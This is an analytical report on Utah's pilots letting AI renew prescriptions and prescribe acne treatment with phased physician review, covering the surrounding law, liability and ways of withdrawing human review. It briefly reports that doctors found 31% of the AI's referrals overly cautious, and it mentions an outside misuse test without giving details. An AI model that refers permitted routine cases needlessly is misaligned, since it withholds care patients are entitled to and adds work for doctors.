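Utah is testing how to withdraw doctors' review in stages. In its pilot, an AI made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions originally written by a doctor. The pilot doesn't involve diagnosis, so it can't show how well AI detects disease.

The patient proves who they are and photographs the medicine's label. The AI checks a prescription database for more recent prescriptions, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in health. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

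The terms are in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
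| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which the company would check only 10% of cases.

The agreement required much less evidence than the FDA did for IDx-DR. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI and the clinician gave the same leading diagnosis 81% of the time. The company's founders co-wrote the study, which did not test renewals. The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score for moving to the next phase.

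The limits on use are stricter, but some of the roughly 190 drugs on the original list are not low-risk. The list excluded injections but included apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Wrongly renewing either could cause serious harm. Utah has since dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

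In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two agreed with the AI in 97% of cases. This figure is biased in the AI's favor, because no second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved, so second opinions could only raise the agreement rate. The doctors also considered 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious.

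The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentions no serious safety incidents, but a doctor had approved every renewal. The office also says it has no robust evidence of benefit yet. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, although the office thinks ordinary users face little risk. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that doctors still had to approve every renewal, so the pilot had not yet tested autonomous use.

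Even if the AI made no dangerous recommendations for 250 patients, its true rate of making them could still be about 1 in 80, so the first phase offers only modest reassurance. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement with doctors does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use alone. It adds that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it wanted to involve the board more in vetting and oversight.

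A newer Utah pilot comes closer to diagnosis. Since October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has graded patients' acne from images of their faces and chosen among eight creams and other skin treatments. Doctors review prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then review at least 10% a month. HealthDay reports that the company met with the licensing board before starting and that a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

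### What the law allows

In the United States, the FDA decides which diagnostic devices companies may sell and for what use, while states decide who may practise medicine and prescribe. IDx-DR needed the FDA's permission to give a result without a doctor, and Doctronic needed Utah to set aside its licensing rules. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The law firm Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) concludes that states will let AI support care, and sometimes deliver it, but will expect licensed people to remain accountable.

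The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override a result and stop the system. The Act does not require a doctor to approve each diagnosis, so it doesn't rule out autonomous use. This requirement for human oversight has not yet taken effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

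The United Kingdom is stricter about X-rays. Its rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report, which Nash and colleagues say makes autonomous reporting illegal. They add that data protection law would let patients opt out of a diagnosis made entirely by software. The UK National Screening Committee does not yet recommend AI in the breast screening programme, even when doctors review its results.

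### Who answers for a mistake?

With advisory AI, the doctor makes the decision and is normally responsible for it. Makers of radiology software usually state this in their instructions. A doctor who accepts a wrong result can't easily blame the software, because checking it was the doctor's job. The maker may therefore bear little of the liability, even if the software's advice made the mistake more likely.

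When AI works alone, no doctor has judged the case. An injured patient might claim against the maker for a faulty product, or against the clinic for taking poor images or failing to arrange a referral. Nash and colleagues write that the UK has no established framework for dividing responsibility between them.

The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. In Utah, patients keep their right to sue Doctronic, and the company must cover claims against the state agencies involved. But the state has agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI authorised. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says courts have not yet settled whether such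 a company has the same responsibility as a doctor.

A maker that pays for its AI's misses has a financial reason to prevent them. That incentive would be weaker in cancer screening, because a patient might not learn of a missed cancer for years and would then have to show that it was visible on the original scan.

### Should review continue until the long-term outcomes are known?

The case for waiting before letting AI work alone is strongest where missed disease takes years to show. A screening programme could send thousands of people home after a faulty AI wrongly cleared them before anyone noticed the fault. Doctors also miss disease, but different doctors tend to miss different cases, whereas one AI can repeat the same error in every clinic that uses it.

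Before using the AI autonomously, a programme can run it in shadow mode and count the cancers that later appear among the people it would have cleared. The programme would still need a trial after that to see how staff behave once they rely on the AI.

The opposing argument is that the shortage of doctors is already harming patients. Nash and colleagues report that the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and that an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), an executive of a Utah hospital group expects up to 40% of the people who now provide care to retire by 2035. Review may also help less than its defenders assume, since doctors sometimes overrule correct results and accept wrong ones.

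People who sell AI have an interest in making the shortage sound urgent. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem is due to difficulty getting prescriptions. Even if both figures are right, renewals account for only part of that difficulty, and Utah has not yet shown that its pilot makes prescriptions easier to get.

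The answer depends largely on what care the patient would otherwise get. Suppose 100 people in a town have diabetic eye disease and only half of them see a specialist. Even a perfect specialist would find only 50 cases, whereas an AI with a sensitivity of 87% would find 87 if everyone took the test at their ordinary clinic. But the test saves sight only if patients then get treatment, so a clinic that can't arrange specialist appointments would gain very little from the AI. If only 60% of the people with a correct positive result saw a specialist, about 52 would be seen, compared with 50 before.

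In English breast screening, two trained readers already examine nearly every scan. Removing them would free their time but would not reach anyone who now goes unscreened. Letting AI work alone early would therefore bring less benefit than in the eye example, while a hidden fault could do just as much harm.

### Starting with negatives or with positives

An AI could first work alone on cases it is confident are negative, as ChestLink does. Most people screened are healthy, so this saves the most work. But nobody then examines the people the AI has wrongly cleared.

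AI could instead act alone only on positives that a further test will check. In breast screening, it might recall the women with the very highest scores while doctors read all the other scans. The clinic would discover each false alarm within weeks, and arbitrators could not dismiss a correct warning. But few women have such high scores, so doctors would save little time. The AI would also need a high threshold for recall, because nearly all the flags that arbitrators dismissed in the AIMS study were false alarms.

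IDx-DR and the tuberculosis software don't fully follow this second approach, because their negative results also stand without review. A laboratory or specialist corrects their false alarms, but not their misses. The misses are more tolerable because IDx-DR screening is repeated every year and there is no better alternative to the tuberculosis software.

Acting on positive results first is safer when the next test is harmless and reliable, such as a sputum test, but less attractive when it is a biopsy, which can hurt the patient and lead to overdiagnosis.

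A programme that starts with negatives can at first let the AI clear only the scans with the lowest scores and have doctors read a random share of them. This check may catch only serious failures. If the AI cleared 6,000 mammograms with a cancer risk of 0.1% each and doctors read 5% of them, those 300 scans would probably include no cancers. Reading them would reveal that the AI had started clearing obvious tumours, but not that its miss rate had doubled.
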